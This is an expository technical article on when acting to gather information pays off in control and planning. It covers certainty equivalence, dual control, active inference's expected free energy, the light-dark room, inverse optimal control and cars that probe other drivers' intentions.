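Let φ(θ) be the cost-to-go for an agent that knows θ exactly. Wang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on J, the equation holds exactly when J(m, P) is the average of φ(θ) over the belief. In that case, learning the true value of θ would not reduce the agent's expected cost. Any other J is this average plus a remainder, and the incentive to explore comes entirely from the remainder.

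Their simplest example is J = m² + λP, where λ is a constant. The left side of the heat equation is λ and the right side is 1. Leaving out terms that the action can't affect, the agent has to minimise

(u − m)² + (λ − 1) × P/(1 + Pu²)

The table gives the result of this calculation for a belief with m = 1 and P = 1.

| λ | Effect of information on the expected cost-to-go | Best action | Variance afterwards |
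|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | raises it | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| 1 | none | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | lowers it | 1.20 | 0.41 |

The average of θ² over the belief is m² + P, so λ = 1 describes an agent that incurs a loss of θ² whatever it does. Learning θ would reveal the size of this loss but not reduce it. With λ = 2, the agent incurs an additional loss of P, the expected squared error of its estimate, which a better estimate would reduce. With λ = 0.5, remaining ignorant in effect reduces the agent's loss, so it acts more weakly than it would under certainty equivalence.

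The last case can't arise from optimal planning by a single agent. Such an agent could always ignore free information and keep its previous plan, so the information can't raise its lowest achievable expected cost. For a true optimal cost-to-go, ∂J/∂P is therefore never smaller than ½ ∂²J/∂m². Wang and colleagues state that their J is generic and need not come from any real control problem. It could be an approximation that a controller uses because the exact function is too hard to compute. A controller with a poor approximation might avoid information that would have helped it.

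In their own matching problem, the condition for certainty equivalence holds only trivially, at the last action, when no later cost remains, so J is 0 and information has no value. One step earlier, the true cost-to-go is P, the expected squared miss of the last action. This creates the same incentive as λ = 2, so for the belief in the table the best action is again 1.20. Wang and colleagues' result covers one step of dynamic programming at a time, so it guarantees certainty equivalence for a whole problem only if the condition holds at every step.

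Whether a system has a dual effect, at least in the 1974 sense, thus depends on its dynamics and sensor, while the value of that effect depends on the objective. The three rows of the table share the same system and starting belief. The value can also depend on how much the agent already knows. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, the cost-to-go is P − γ when the variance exceeds a tolerance γ, and 0 otherwise. Information helps such an agent only until the variance falls to γ.

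An agent's knowledge can still depend on its goal when information is worthless to it. Suppose two agents measure the same θ and both have a cost-to-go that satisfies the heat equation. One wants its action to match θ, and the other wants its action to match 3θ. Starting from m = 1 and P = 1, they choose actions of 1 and 3 and end with variances of 0.5 and 0.1, respectively. They differ in the same way as the two boats with the unknown engine, except that these agents are right to ignore their uncertainty. So the fact that certainty equivalence is optimal is not evidence that an agent's world model is independent of its goal.

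### A drone that flies too fast for its estimator

Real machines often have nonlinear dynamics, so the 1974 theorem does not cover them. In *Revisiting Certainty Equivalence*, Engelsman and Klein (2026) study a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. It has four control inputs, one for thrust and three for torque, but six ways to move, so it has to tilt to go sideways. Its estimator approximates the dynamics with a linear model around the current estimate. The accuracy of that approximation depends on how the drone is flying, which the controller determines.

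The drone flew around a figure of eight at several speeds. With an ordinary controller that treats the estimates as the truth, the typical error in estimated position was 1.9 millimetres at 1 metre per second and 31 millimetres at 10.6 metres per second. A more demanding task therefore led to worse estimates, whereas with the unknown engine, stronger pushes led to better ones.

Engelsman and Klein then changed the controller so that it makes weaker corrections when the estimator's output indicates strongly correlated errors. At the highest speed, the error in estimated position fell from 31 to 19 millimetres. The requested path was the same, so the change in the control law had improved the estimates. The drone's average distance from the path also fell, from 12.3 to 7.8 metres. At the lowest speed, the new controller did slightly worse on both measures.

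The cause of the improved tracking is less certain. An error of 31 millimetres in the estimated position is tiny compared with a tracking error of 12.3 metres, and the ordinary controller often pushed the rotors to their limits, so some of the gain may come from gentler control. Even the better result is poor for a course that Engelsman and Klein describe as fitting in a box 10 metres long and 5 metres wide.

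They also plot an index of uncertainty that rises sharply when the drone suddenly moves sideways, and rises more for faster movements. They define the index as the determinant of a correlation matrix, which should fall as errors become more correlated. The measured estimation errors are therefore better evidence than the index that estimation and control remain coupled.

The same problem can be worse when a sensor fails briefly. The estimate drifts, and the controller corrects for a departure from the path that never happened. *Estimation-Aware Control on Quadrotor State Manifolds via Anisotropic Covariance Filtering* (Engelsman and Klein, 2026) describes a method that addresses this by weakening corrections only in the directions where the estimate is poor. Engelsman and Klein tried it with six types of controller. With one of these, at 10 metres per second, it reduced tracking error by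 24 percent and estimation error by 33 percent.

Both methods are forms of caution. The drone responds less strongly to unreliable estimates, and its estimates improve as a by-product. Neither method makes it manoeuvre to gain information, even though Engelsman and Klein note that movement can make poorly observed parts of the state observable again.

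## Agents with curiosity written into the objective

A dual controller gathers information only when doing so will improve its later control. *Active inference*, a framework that grew out of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of the brain, gives its agents an objective that also rewards learning directly. If any agent's curiosity can be independent of its goals, an active inference agent's should be.

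Friston's *free-energy principle* describes living things as acting to keep surprise low. The surprise of an observation is the negative logarithm of its probability under the agent's model. Surprise is usually too hard to compute, so the theory uses an upper bound, the *variational free energy*. Minimising this bound for observations already made amounts to approximate Bayesian inference. The agent chooses actions by minimising a related quantity, the *expected free energy*, for observations it has yet to make.

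### An information term and a preference term

An active-inference agent's goal takes the form of a probability distribution over observations, p̃(y), which gives high probability to the readings the agent wants. For a thermostat it might peak at 20 degrees. Let q stand for the agent's actual predictions. The expected free energy of an action u is

G(u) = average of [ln q(x | u) − ln p̃(x, y)]

where the average runs over the states x and observations y that the agent predicts. By a common convention, p̃(x, y) combines the preferences with the belief that the agent would hold after each observation, so p̃(x, y) = p̃(y) × q(x | y, u). Substituting this and splitting the logarithm gives

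G(u) = −average of ln [q(x | y, u) / q(x | u)] − average of ln p̃(y)

The first average is the expected *information gain*, which measures how far the observation is likely to move the belief and is never negative. The second average is higher when the agent expects readings it prefers. Both averages have a minus sign in G, so an agent that minimises G seeks both information and preferred readings. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is 0.69 nats.

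*Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, by Champion, Bowman and colleagues, expresses an agent's goal as a probability distribution. It keeps this target distribution, which describes what the agent wants, separate from the forecast distribution, which predicts the future. Every q in the formula belongs to the forecast, so the agent's preferences play no part when it updates its belief by Bayes' rule.

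### Why the information term can drop out

For Gaussian beliefs, the information gain is half the logarithm of the ratio of the variance before the observation to the variance after it. In the example of the boat with the known engine, the variance was 2 before the first reading and 0.667 after it, so the gain is ½ ln 3, or 0.55 nats, whichever push the agent chooses. The gain therefore can't affect the choice, and the agent only steers its expected reading towards the preferred one.

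Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries (2021), in *On Epistemics in Expected Free Energy for Linear Gaussian State Space Models*, prove this for linear-Gaussian models with additive control, where the action adds a push to the state. In their two-dimensional test, pushes of 1 and 10 along each axis both gave an information gain of 1.386 nats. Only the randomness of the push could change the gain. Raising the push's variance from 1 to 2 increased the gain from 1.39 to 1.61 nats, wherever the push was aimed.

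No push changes the variances in such systems, so they have no dual effect and their information term is constant. For the same reason, certainty equivalence is optimal for them under the 1974 theorem. Corva shows that if the planned variances do not depend on the actions, neither does the information term. The reverse holds whenever each observation is a single number.

The result changes if the action multiplies the state instead of adding to it, because the action then multiplies the uncertainty too. Koudahl and colleagues computed the information gain for four multipliers. The last column, calculated from their settings, gives the variance remaining along each axis after the observation.

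| Multiplier | Information gain (nats) | Variance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 4.62 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 9.21 | 1.00 |

Information gain measures how much uncertainty an observation removes, so an agent can increase it by creating uncertainty first. A large information gain therefore does not guarantee an accurate belief. An agent that cared only about information gain would multiply its state by 100 rather than by 0.1, even though it would then know its position less precisely.

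When Koudahl and colleagues added a preference, they concluded that agents minimising the full expected free energy "do not exhibit epistemic drives under any circumstances". Their argument splits G differently, into *risk* and *ambiguity*. Risk is the divergence between the predicted and preferred distributions of readings, and ambiguity is the average unpredictability of the reading once the state is known. In these models ambiguity depends only on the sensor noise, so it is constant and the agent's choices depend only on risk.

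For multiplicative control, this conclusion depends on how one divides up G, as they acknowledge. In one of their tests, leaving the state alone and doubling it both scored 5.27 on the preference term, but the information gain was 1.79 nats for doubling and 1.10 for leaving it alone, so the agent preferred doubling. Under the original split, the agent chose doubling out of curiosity, while under the other it did so because doubling gave a better match to the preferred distribution. With additive control and a fixed amount of noise in the push, the two splits don't disagree, since the information term and the ambiguity are both constant.

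### A sensor that gets worse with distance

Corva brings curiosity back by changing only the sensor. The boat still moves by x′ = x + u + w, starting with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but the variance of the measurement noise now grows with position:

R(x) = 1 + x²

A push of 0 leaves the boat where the noise variance is about 1, and a push of 2 takes it to where the noise variance is about 5. The predicted variance of the position is 2 in both cases. The rest follows from the Kalman filter:

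| Push | Noise variance | Gain | Information gain (nats) | Variance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2/3 | ½ ln 3 = 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 5 | 2/7 | ½ ln (7/5) = 0.17 | 1.43 |

Staying put now provides about three times as much information as moving, so the information term can affect the choice.

Whether it does depends on how strong the preference is. Suppose the agent prefers readings around 3, with a preferred variance s. The average squared distance of the reading from 3 is 12 if the boat stays and 8 if it moves, and the preference term divides this by 2s. With s = 1, moving is better by 2 nats on preference and worse by 0.38 nats on information, so the agent moves. With s = 10, the advantage on preference shrinks to 0.2 nats, so the agent stays. Both agents are equally curious in the sense that they have the same information term, but they collect different data because one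 has a sharper preference.

Corva's general theorem covers linear dynamics with additive control and a linear sensor with state-dependent noise. It has three conditions:

- the noise varies continuously with the state and never vanishes;
- none of the sensor's channels is redundant;
- the agent's actions can take the predicted state to places where the noise differs.

Under these conditions, the variance after an observation depends on the actions, so no Kalman filter with noise levels chosen in advance can reproduce the agent's beliefs.

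For the information term to vary too, the differences in noise must change the total amount of information. They always do when the sensor gives a single number, but not always when it gives two. Suppose there are two hidden quantities, each with a predicted variance of 1 and its own sensor. In one place the sensors have noise variances of 1 and 2, and in another place 2 and 1. The agent's choice of place determines which quantity's variance falls to 0.5 and which falls to 0.67, but the agent gains 0.55 nats either way. If its task involved only one of the quantities, the agent would have a reason to prefer one place, but the information term would be the same for both.

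The theorem also concerns an approximate belief. With state-dependent noise, the exact belief is no longer Gaussian, and Corva's agent uses a filter that approximates it as Gaussian by evaluating the noise at the predicted position. Corva leaves open whether the exact belief has a dual effect in the 1974 sense.

Corva also simulated a maze with a reward hidden in one of two arms and a cue that revealed which one. One agent modelled its cue sensor as accurate only near the cue, while a second modelled it as equally noisy at any distance. When the cue was in the arm that both agents initially favoured, they both went there. The first agent read the cue and crossed to the other arm, while the second stayed.

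When the cue was moved off the usual route, the first agent did not head towards it. Its information term favoured the detour by 1.72 nats, but its preference term favoured the usual route by 4.49 nats. The agent planned only one step ahead, so it could not take into account the later value of knowing which arm was correct.

### A bonus for information, or only what it saves

Feldbaum's controller values information only for how useful it will be later. The difference shows up in a game with two hidden fair coins, one copper and one silver. The agent may look at one coin and must then call heads or tails. It earns 1 if its call matches the copper coin.

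Looking at either coin gives the agent one bit of information. Without looking, the agent expects to earn 0.5. After seeing the copper coin, it is certain to earn 1, so that information is worth 0.5. After seeing the silver coin, it still expects to earn 0.5, so that information is worth 0. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, traces this way of valuing information to the decision theorists Howard, Raiffa and Schlaifer.

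Standard expected free energy assigns the same score to looking at either coin. It scores fixed sequences of actions, in which a later action can't depend on an earlier observation. "Look at the copper coin, then call heads" and "look at the silver coin, then call heads" each win half the time, so their preference terms are equal. Their information terms are also equal.

A designer can adjust how much reward the agent will give up for information, but no single setting is right for both coins. If preferences are proportional to exp(λ × reward), as Wei suggests, each nat is worth 1/λ units of reward. With λ = 1, the agent would give up as much as 0.69 to see either coin. Setting λ to 1.39 lowers this limit to 0.5, which is correct for the copper coin, but the limit is the same for the silver one. With a very large λ, the agent would give up almost nothing to see either.

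Sophisticated inference, a recursive version, does better because it lets later actions depend on what the agent observes. It correctly values the copper coin at 0.5, but the bonus still leads it to sacrifice up to 0.69/λ of reward for the silver one. That error disappears as λ grows. In the same limit, *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) finds that standard active inference maximises reward only one step ahead, while the recursive version does so over any finite horizon.

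The bonus also doesn't account for how the objective changes the value of information. In the two-step engine problem, a push of 1.63 provides about 1.02 nats about the engine's strength whether the penalty on effort is 1 or 0.2, so an information bonus would be the same in both cases. But that knowledge reduces the expected loss more under the lower penalty, and the weight in Bar-Shalom and Tse's probing term reflects this difference.

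A bonus is easier to compute than the future savings. A large enough bonus could also get the cautious controller to start its engine once, which it would otherwise never do.

Wei gives this idea some theoretical support. He compares the standard agent with a planner that, like Bar-Shalom and Tse's cautious controller, acts as if it will learn nothing more. He derives upper bounds on how much reward each loses relative to the optimum, and the information bonus makes the agent's bound smaller. The proof assumes that rewards are large enough that the agent isn't distracted, and that every observation provides at least 2 nats, which rules out the coin game. A smaller upper bound on the loss also doesn't show that the agent actually loses less.

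### Does free energy explain curiosity?

Supporters of active inference often present the information term as a consequence of the free-energy principle. They argue that if agents must minimise free energy, they should choose actions that will keep it low in future. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) object in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* that choosing actions this way would discourage exploration.

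Variational free energy rewards beliefs that explain the observation and penalises beliefs for moving away from the prior. Millidge and colleagues apply the same formula to future observations and call the result the *free energy of the future*. The penalty for moving away from the prior becomes a penalty on information gain, so an agent that minimised this quantity would pursue its preferences while learning as little as possible. Subtracting the information gain from this quantity gives the expected free energy. They conclude that the information-gain term is "present by construction". *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* (2021), also from within the field, likewise describes expected free energy as "explicitly constructed to elicit information-seeking behavior".

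An alternative objective starts from the divergence between the future an agent predicts and the future it desires. It keeps the information term but adds a reward for states where observations are hard to predict, which can cancel the information term's benefit. In Corva's example, the two terms total 0.55 nats for staying and 0.97 for moving, leaving out a shared constant, so they favour moving to the place with the worse sensor.

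De Vries, Nuijten and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, offer a derivation in reply. They multiply the agent's model by its preferences and by factors called *epistemic priors*. One of these favours policies that keep many future states possible, and another favours states that produce predictable observations. Minimising the ordinary variational free energy of this enlarged model minimises the expected free energy plus a penalty for complexity. The framework reduces to pure goal-seeking without the information terms, and to the design of maximally informative experiments without the risk term.

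The theorem shows that planning with curiosity can be a form of inference, but not that inference alone produces curiosity, because de Vries and colleagues choose the epistemic priors so that the information terms appear. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025) points out that these priors are functions of the beliefs the agent is trying to compute. Justifying the objective through this derivation therefore requires explaining why an agent should have these priors.

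Kenny (2025), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, does not use expected free energy. His agent minimises a single divergence between its predictions and its model of the world, both for perception and for action. He shows that this divergence is at least as large as a preference term minus the information gain, and argues that minimising it tends to increase the information gain but is not guaranteed to. The tendency may be weak, because for future steps the divergence reduces to a comparison of predicted and preferred states, which does not depend on the sensor. Such an agent would have no reason to go where Corva's sensor works better unless it also preferred to be there.

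Champion and colleagues find that the definition of expected free energy is unsettled. They examine four formulas that the literature treats as versions of it. If preferences concern observations, all four follow from one definition, but they report that nobody has rigorously justified that definition. If preferences concern states, there is a justified definition, but only two of the formulas follow from it, and these don't include the one that splits expected free energy into information and preference.

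The first option also restricts the preferences an agent can have. In the example of the machine that may have a fault, the ordinary sensor raises an alarm for 80 percent of faulty machines and 20 percent of sound ones. Whatever the probability of a fault, the alarm rate must therefore be between 20 and 80 percent. An owner who wanted alarms only 1 percent of the time could not express this as a preference consistent with the sensor.

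An information bonus may still be a good design choice, but the free-energy principle alone doesn't justify one. The justification has to come from how well agents perform with the bonus, as in Wei's analysis.

### Reading curiosity without knowing the goal

When an agent's curiosity comes from a pure information bonus, an observer can interpret it without knowing the agent's goal. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) describes such an agent, called PRIME. Its preference term is constant, and it seeks only information about the parameters of its environment, such as the strength of an engine. Its objective has no term for information about the state because, for an agent that sees the state directly, that term would just reward unpredictable outcomes.

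For the boat with the unknown engine, the information that a push u provides about the engine is

½ ln (1 + Pu²/Q)

The formula contains the agent's uncertainty P and the noise variance Q, but no target and no penalty on effort. An observer who knew the agent's model and belief could calculate how much the agent would learn from each push.

The observer could calculate the same term for an agent that also has preferences, but could not predict the agent's actions from that term alone. The observer also could not infer curiosity from the actions. With Corva's sensor, a boat that stays at 0 might prefer 0, or it might have a weak preference for 3 and be staying for the better readings. Similarly, a robot that heads for the bright side of a light-dark room might prefer to be there or might be going there for better readings.

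Even someone who can see the agent's entire belief can't tell what it is curious about, in Feldbaum's sense, without knowing its objective. If the payoff in the coin game depended on the silver coin instead, the agent's beliefs and the information in each look would stay the same, but the values of the two looks would swap.

Even a pure information bonus depends on which variables the model contains. An agent whose model leaves out the silver coin has nothing to learn from looking at it. If a designer left the coin out because it doesn't affect the payoff, the goal has already shaped what the agent can be curious about.

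## Telling a need for information from a liking for the place where it is found

A robot that heads for a lamp may value being there, or it may need the better sensor readings it gets in the light. The standard setting for this problem is the *light-dark room*. *Belief space planning assuming maximum likelihood observations* (Platt, Tedrake and colleagues, 2010) introduced it as a test for planners that must gather information before they can finish a task.

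In Platt and colleagues' room, a robot moves on a plane and has to reach a target at the origin. Its sensor reports its position with noise of variance ½(5 − x)², where x is the horizontal coordinate. The variance is 12.5 at the target and falls to zero at x = 5, where the light is strongest. The robot starts with a belief centred on (2, 2), but it is really at (2.5, 0). In the best plan they found, the robot moves away from the target into the light, stays there for a while and then goes back to the target. In their simulation, the robot first moved as if its mistaken belief were true, corrected the mistake as it entered the light, and then moved almost straight to the target.

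Planners that ignore uncertainty skip the detour. *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs* (2022) uses a one-dimensional version of the problem in which the agent has to choose to stop at the target. A planner called QMDP, which assumes that all uncertainty will vanish after its next action, heads directly for the target but rarely stops there because its position estimate is too uncertain. The planners that score best go to the light first. A simple hand-written rule also goes to the light first, then takes a single long step to the target. An observer would see roughly the same path from this rule as from the best planners, even though the rule never calculates the value of a better reading.

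*Belief Space Planning for Risk Signal Temporal Logic via Mixed-Integer Convex Programming* (2026) still uses the room, but adds a second lamp and a gap between two obstacles that is too narrow for the robot to enter until it has reduced its uncertainty.

### Two reasons for the same detour

A simplified room shows why the path alone can be ambiguous. The lamp is at horizontal position 5 and the target is at 0. The agent knows that it starts at horizontal position 2, but it knows nothing about its vertical position. It can measure its vertical position once, at any horizontal position s it chooses, with noise of standard deviation σ|s − 5|. It then walks to where it thinks the target is.

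Let each of the two walks cost half the squared horizontal distance, and let missing the target cost the square of the miss. An agent that likes the lamp also pays c(s − 5)² for stopping away from it. The expected cost is

½(s − 2)² + ½s² + σ²(s − 5)² + c(s − 5)²

The third term is the expected squared miss and the fourth is the liking for the lamp. They have the same form, so the best stop depends only on the sum σ² + c. If the sum is 0, the agent stops at 1, halfway to the target. If the sum is 1, it first walks away from the target and stops at 3. An agent with σ = 1 and no liking for the lamp therefore makes the same detour as an agent with a perfect sensor and c = 1.

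The two agents differ in how accurately they finish. The first agent's reading at 3 has a standard deviation of 2, so that agent typically misses the target by about 2, while the second agent never misses. An observer who watches many runs can estimate σ from the scatter of the misses and then subtract σ² from the sum to find c.

### Tracking the agent's belief

*Inverse optimal control* infers the costs, and sometimes the sensor noise, that would make an observed behaviour optimal or nearly so. In *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty* (2023), Straub, Koeppl and colleagues developed a version for agents that can't see their state exactly and tested whether it could tell the two explanations of the detour apart.

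In their room, each position reading has noise of standard deviation σ|x − 5|, where x is again the horizontal coordinate. The agent has 50 time steps and minimises the expected value of

(final distance from target)² + Σ [½u² + c(x − 5)²]

where u is the push at each step. Averaged over the agent's belief, the first term includes the variance of the final position, so even an agent with c = 0 has a reason to visit the lamp. A positive c adds a liking for being there.

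The observer sees only the agent's positions, not its readings, estimates or pushes. This makes the calculation difficult, because a misleading early reading can affect the agent's movements for many steps. The current position is therefore enough to predict the next one only when combined with the agent's current estimate. Since the observer can't see that estimate, Straub and colleagues keep a probability distribution over it.

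For any candidate values of σ, c and the target, the method works as follows:

1. Calculate how an agent with those values would steer and how it would update its estimate.
2. Predict the agent's next position and next estimate together.
3. Record how probable the position that the agent actually reached was under this prediction.
4. Use that position to revise the distribution over the agent's estimate, and repeat for the next step.

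Multiplying the recorded probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole path. The method searches for the values that maximize this likelihood.

The boat with the known engine illustrates step 4. Suppose it is 3 units from the buoy, and its controller pushes it back by 0.618 of the estimated distance. The observer can see the distance but not the controller's estimate, which the observer at first assumes is around 3, with a variance of 0.618. The observer then expects the boat to move about 1.85 units. If it moves only 1 unit, the cause may be drift, or the controller may think the boat is closer to the buoy than it is. With a drift variance of 1, drift is the likelier cause, but the observer still lowers the guess about the controller's estimate from 3 to 2.74 and uses the new guess to predict the next push. An observer who assumed that the controller could see the distance would attribute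 the whole shortfall to chance and ignore it when predicting the next push.

Straub and colleagues compared their method with a baseline that makes this assumption. The baseline uses maximum causal entropy, an established approach that attributes variation in behaviour to randomness in the agent's choices. They simulated 100 paths by an agent with σ = 0.2 and c = 0, which went to the lamp only because it needed better readings. Both methods found the target. The belief-tracking method also recovered values close to the true σ and c, but the baseline gave the wrong σ and explained the detour as a liking for the lamp's side of the room. In a model where the agent always knows its position, better readings have no value, so only a liking can explain the detour.

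### How far the result goes

That comparison uses a single setting of the parameters. Straub and colleagues also ran 100 other settings, with 50 paths for each, and the results were more mixed. The two methods estimated c about equally well, and the baseline estimated the target more accurately. But the baseline clearly failed to estimate σ, which the new method estimated fairly accurately.

These settings all had a c of at least 0.01, so none repeated the case in which the agent had no liking at all. The cost function may also explain why the baseline did better on c here. It penalizes the agent for being away from the lamp at every step, but for missing the target only once. With c = 0.1, standing at x = 2 adds 0.9 to the cost per step, or about 44 over the whole run. A liking that strong probably determines most of the path, so a need for information would explain little of it.

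The advantage of tracking beliefs is clearer in the other four tasks. For each, Straub and colleagues drew 100 sets of four parameters: the cost of effort, the cost of moving at the end, the motor noise and the sensor noise. The table gives the median error as a fraction of the true value.

| Task | Belief tracking | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-jointed arm | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Walking to a target | 0.31 | 1.99 |
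| Swinging up a pendulum | 0.12 | 2.21 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.41 | 3.82 |

In the reaching task, the baseline estimated the noise badly even when it was given the agent's true control signals. Its main weakness there was that it had no model of what the agent could see.

All these agents were simulated, and they planned and updated their estimates as the method assumes. The observer also knew the form of the dynamics and the noise and had only a few parameters to fit. Straub and colleagues expect inaccurate results when a belief has several peaks, as when a robot can't tell which of two similar rooms it is in. They also expect different combinations of parameters to fit the same behaviour when there are many more of them.

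The observer also has to assume something about how the agent plans. Straub and colleagues simulated a second agent that updated its estimate sensibly but planned as if that estimate were exact. This agent detoured to the lamp only when c was positive, so its detour was a sign of liking, however poor its sensor was.

In the simplified room, an agent with σ = 1 and c = 1 that ignores its uncertainty when it plans leaves the third term out of its calculation, so it stops at 3 because of its liking alone. Its reading there has a standard deviation of 2, and it typically misses by about 2. An agent with σ = 1 and c = 0 that plans for its uncertainty stops at the same place with the same scatter. An observer who wrongly assumed that the first agent planned for its uncertainty would conclude that it had no liking for the lamp, and watching more runs would not correct the mistake.

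### Many pairs of beliefs and goals

Economists have the same difficulty when they infer preferences from choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys their methods alongside those of machine learning. Without further restrictions, behaviour doesn't determine a unique combination of rewards, beliefs about what actions do, and discounting of the future. Rawat and Rust count 321 such unknowns in a problem with 10 states and 3 actions, but only 20 numbers in a complete description of the agent's behaviour.

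Rewards remain ambiguous even when the observer knows the agent's beliefs and discount factor. Suppose an agent pays a toll whenever it leaves a place and, on arriving at the next, gets a rebate equal to that place's toll, suitably discounted. Over a long journey the tolls and rebates cancel, apart from an amount fixed by the starting point, so the agent behaves as it would without them. Now suppose an observer's estimate of the agent's reward includes the expected rebates. If the floor becomes slippery, the agent will arrive at different places from those used to calculate the rebates, and the payments will no longer cancel. Two reward functions that fitted the old behaviour equally well can then predict different behaviour.

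Knowing either an agent's goals or its beliefs makes it easier to infer the other. Rawat and Rust describe work by Anderson and colleagues on professional tennis players, who choose where to aim each serve. It is reasonable to assume that the server wants to win the game, so the choices reveal what the server believes about the chances of winning with each serve. Even then, inferring those beliefs requires some restrictions on the form they can take.

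Recent work has applied inverse methods to agents that choose what to observe. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) treats a Bayesian agent that gathers information at a cost and then acts on it. It gives necessary and sufficient conditions for some combination of a utility function and an information cost to explain the agent's choices. Since many combinations may fit, the method estimates a set of them. In the simplified room, the corresponding set inferred from the stops alone would be every pair with σ² + c = 1.

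*Learning An Active Inference Model of Driver Perception and Control* (2023) instead fits a model to recordings of people following other cars in ordinary traffic. The model allows the driver's picture of traffic to be inaccurate, and the method estimates both this inaccuracy and the driver's preferences. This requires an assumption about how that accuracy is distributed. If the assumption is wrong, a driver who keeps a long gap because they judge the other car's speed poorly could look like one who prefers long gaps.

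### What past behaviour can predict

An observer can also fail to predict what the agent will do next, even though this may not require settling the agent's beliefs and goal. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show this under generous assumptions in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. Their observer knows what the agent wants and sees the results of every available decision. The agent chooses optimally according to its model of the world, and that model correctly predicts the results of each decision in the environment where the observer has watched the agent.

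In one example, an AI chooses between two treatments. Forty percent of patients naturally have good blood pressure, and among these, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. The AI must now treat patients who all take a second drug that gives them good blood pressure. The observer doesn't know how well the AI expects each treatment to work for the other 60 percent, who would not have good blood pressure without the drug. In one model that fits all the data, treatment 1 works for two thirds of them and treatment 0 for none. In another, treatment 0 works for all of them and treatment 1 for none.

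Over the whole population, the first model gives success rates of 80 percent for treatment 1 and 20 percent for treatment 0. The second gives 40 percent for treatment 1 and 80 percent for treatment 0. An AI with the first model would choose treatment 1 and an AI with the second would choose treatment 0, though their earlier behaviour would not distinguish them.

Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision after such a change, which depends largely on how common the new condition was before. If 90 percent of patients had naturally good blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, treatment 1 would work for at least 90 percent of all patients on the second drug and treatment 0 for at most 55 percent, so the observer could rule out treatment 0. In this example, the observer can rule it out whenever more than two thirds of patients had naturally good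 blood pressure.

An observer who doesn't know the agent's goal can't use its past behaviour to rule out any decision without an assumption that links the goal to something the observer can measure. Someone trying to infer a language model's values from its actions is usually in this position. Observing the agent in more environments narrows the possibilities, as long as the observer knows how the environments differ. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns only that something has changed, and not how, the observer again can't rule out any decision from its earlier behaviour.

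### Changing the room

These results are a reason to run experiments rather than observe the agent for longer. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that observing an agent in two environments can identify its rewards up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in the two environments. In the light-dark room, the experimenter can instead change what the agent needs to find out.

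The most direct experiment is to tell the agent its position before it sets off. The table shows how three agents in the simplified room would respond. All three stop at 3 in the ordinary room. The last column shows a different experiment, in which the penalty for missing the target is a tenth of its original size.

| Agent | Typical miss in the ordinary room | Stop when told its position | Stop when misses are cheap |
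|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 1, c = 0, plans for its uncertainty | 2 | 1 | 1.36 |
| σ = 0, c = 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| σ = 1, c = 1, ignores its uncertainty | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Only the first agent stops taking the detour when it knows its own position. The experiment also distinguishes the first agent from the third, which observing them in the ordinary room could not do, however long we watched. For an agent with mixed motives, we can calculate the liking c from the new stop s, using c = (s − 1)/(5 − s). An agent with σ² = 0.5 and c = 0.5 that plans for its uncertainty would move its stop from 3 to 2.33.

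Lighting the whole room evenly is a less decisive test. Every stop is then equally informative, so the first agent stops at 1. An agent that likes the lamp's location still stops at 3, but an agent that likes brightness also stops at 1, because every stop is now bright. Telling the agent its position distinguishes this agent from the first because it doesn't change the lighting.

Making the penalty for misses small helps to identify curiosity of the kind that active inference builds into the objective. An agent with a bonus for information would still visit the lamp, whereas an agent that wanted the information only to hit the target would mostly stop visiting it. If the experimenter told the curious agent its position, it would skip the lamp because it would have nothing left to learn there. An agent that liked the lamp's location would make the detour in both experiments.

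The experiment requires the agent to believe what the experimenter tells it. An agent that distrusted the message would still want its own reading, and its visit to the lamp would look like a liking for the place. An agent following the hand-written rule from the one-dimensional room would also keep going to the light after being told its position, because the rule has no step for using the message. A detour that continues after the message could therefore come from a fixed routine, which the agent's designer may have chosen only because the light used to be useful.

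## Machines that act to learn what a person wants

A driver who needs to change lanes often edges over a little and watches whether the car alongside makes room. The driver is probing a hidden state, which is the other person's intention or driving style. Sometimes a machine has to do what a person wants before it has learned what that is, and then the unknown is the machine's own objective.

### Edging over to test another driver

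Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, gave a simulated autonomous car an objective that rewards such tests. The car doesn't know whether the human driver nearby is attentive or distracted. At each step its reward is

H(b) − H(b′) + λ × (reward for driving well)

H(b) is the entropy of the car's belief, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when both possibilities are equally likely. b′ is the belief after the driver reacts. The difference is an information bonus, like the one in active inference. The last term keeps the car from causing a collision while it tests the driver. Sadigh and colleagues chose its weight λ by experiment.

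The car predicts reactions using a model in which the driver also maximises a reward. Sadigh and colleagues estimated that reward from people's driving in a simulator, then reduced the weight on avoiding collisions to represent a distracted driver. The car calculates how each type of driver would respond to a manoeuvre, and the bonus favours manoeuvres to which the types would respond differently.

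In a made-up case, the car starts with a probability of 0.5 that the driver is attentive. If the car stays in its lane, both types of driver keep their speed and the car learns nothing. If it edges over, an attentive driver slows down with probability 0.9 and a distracted one with probability 0.2. The probability that the driver is attentive then rises to 0.82 if the driver slows down and falls to 0.11 otherwise. On average, edging over gives the car 0.28 nats of information about the driver's type.

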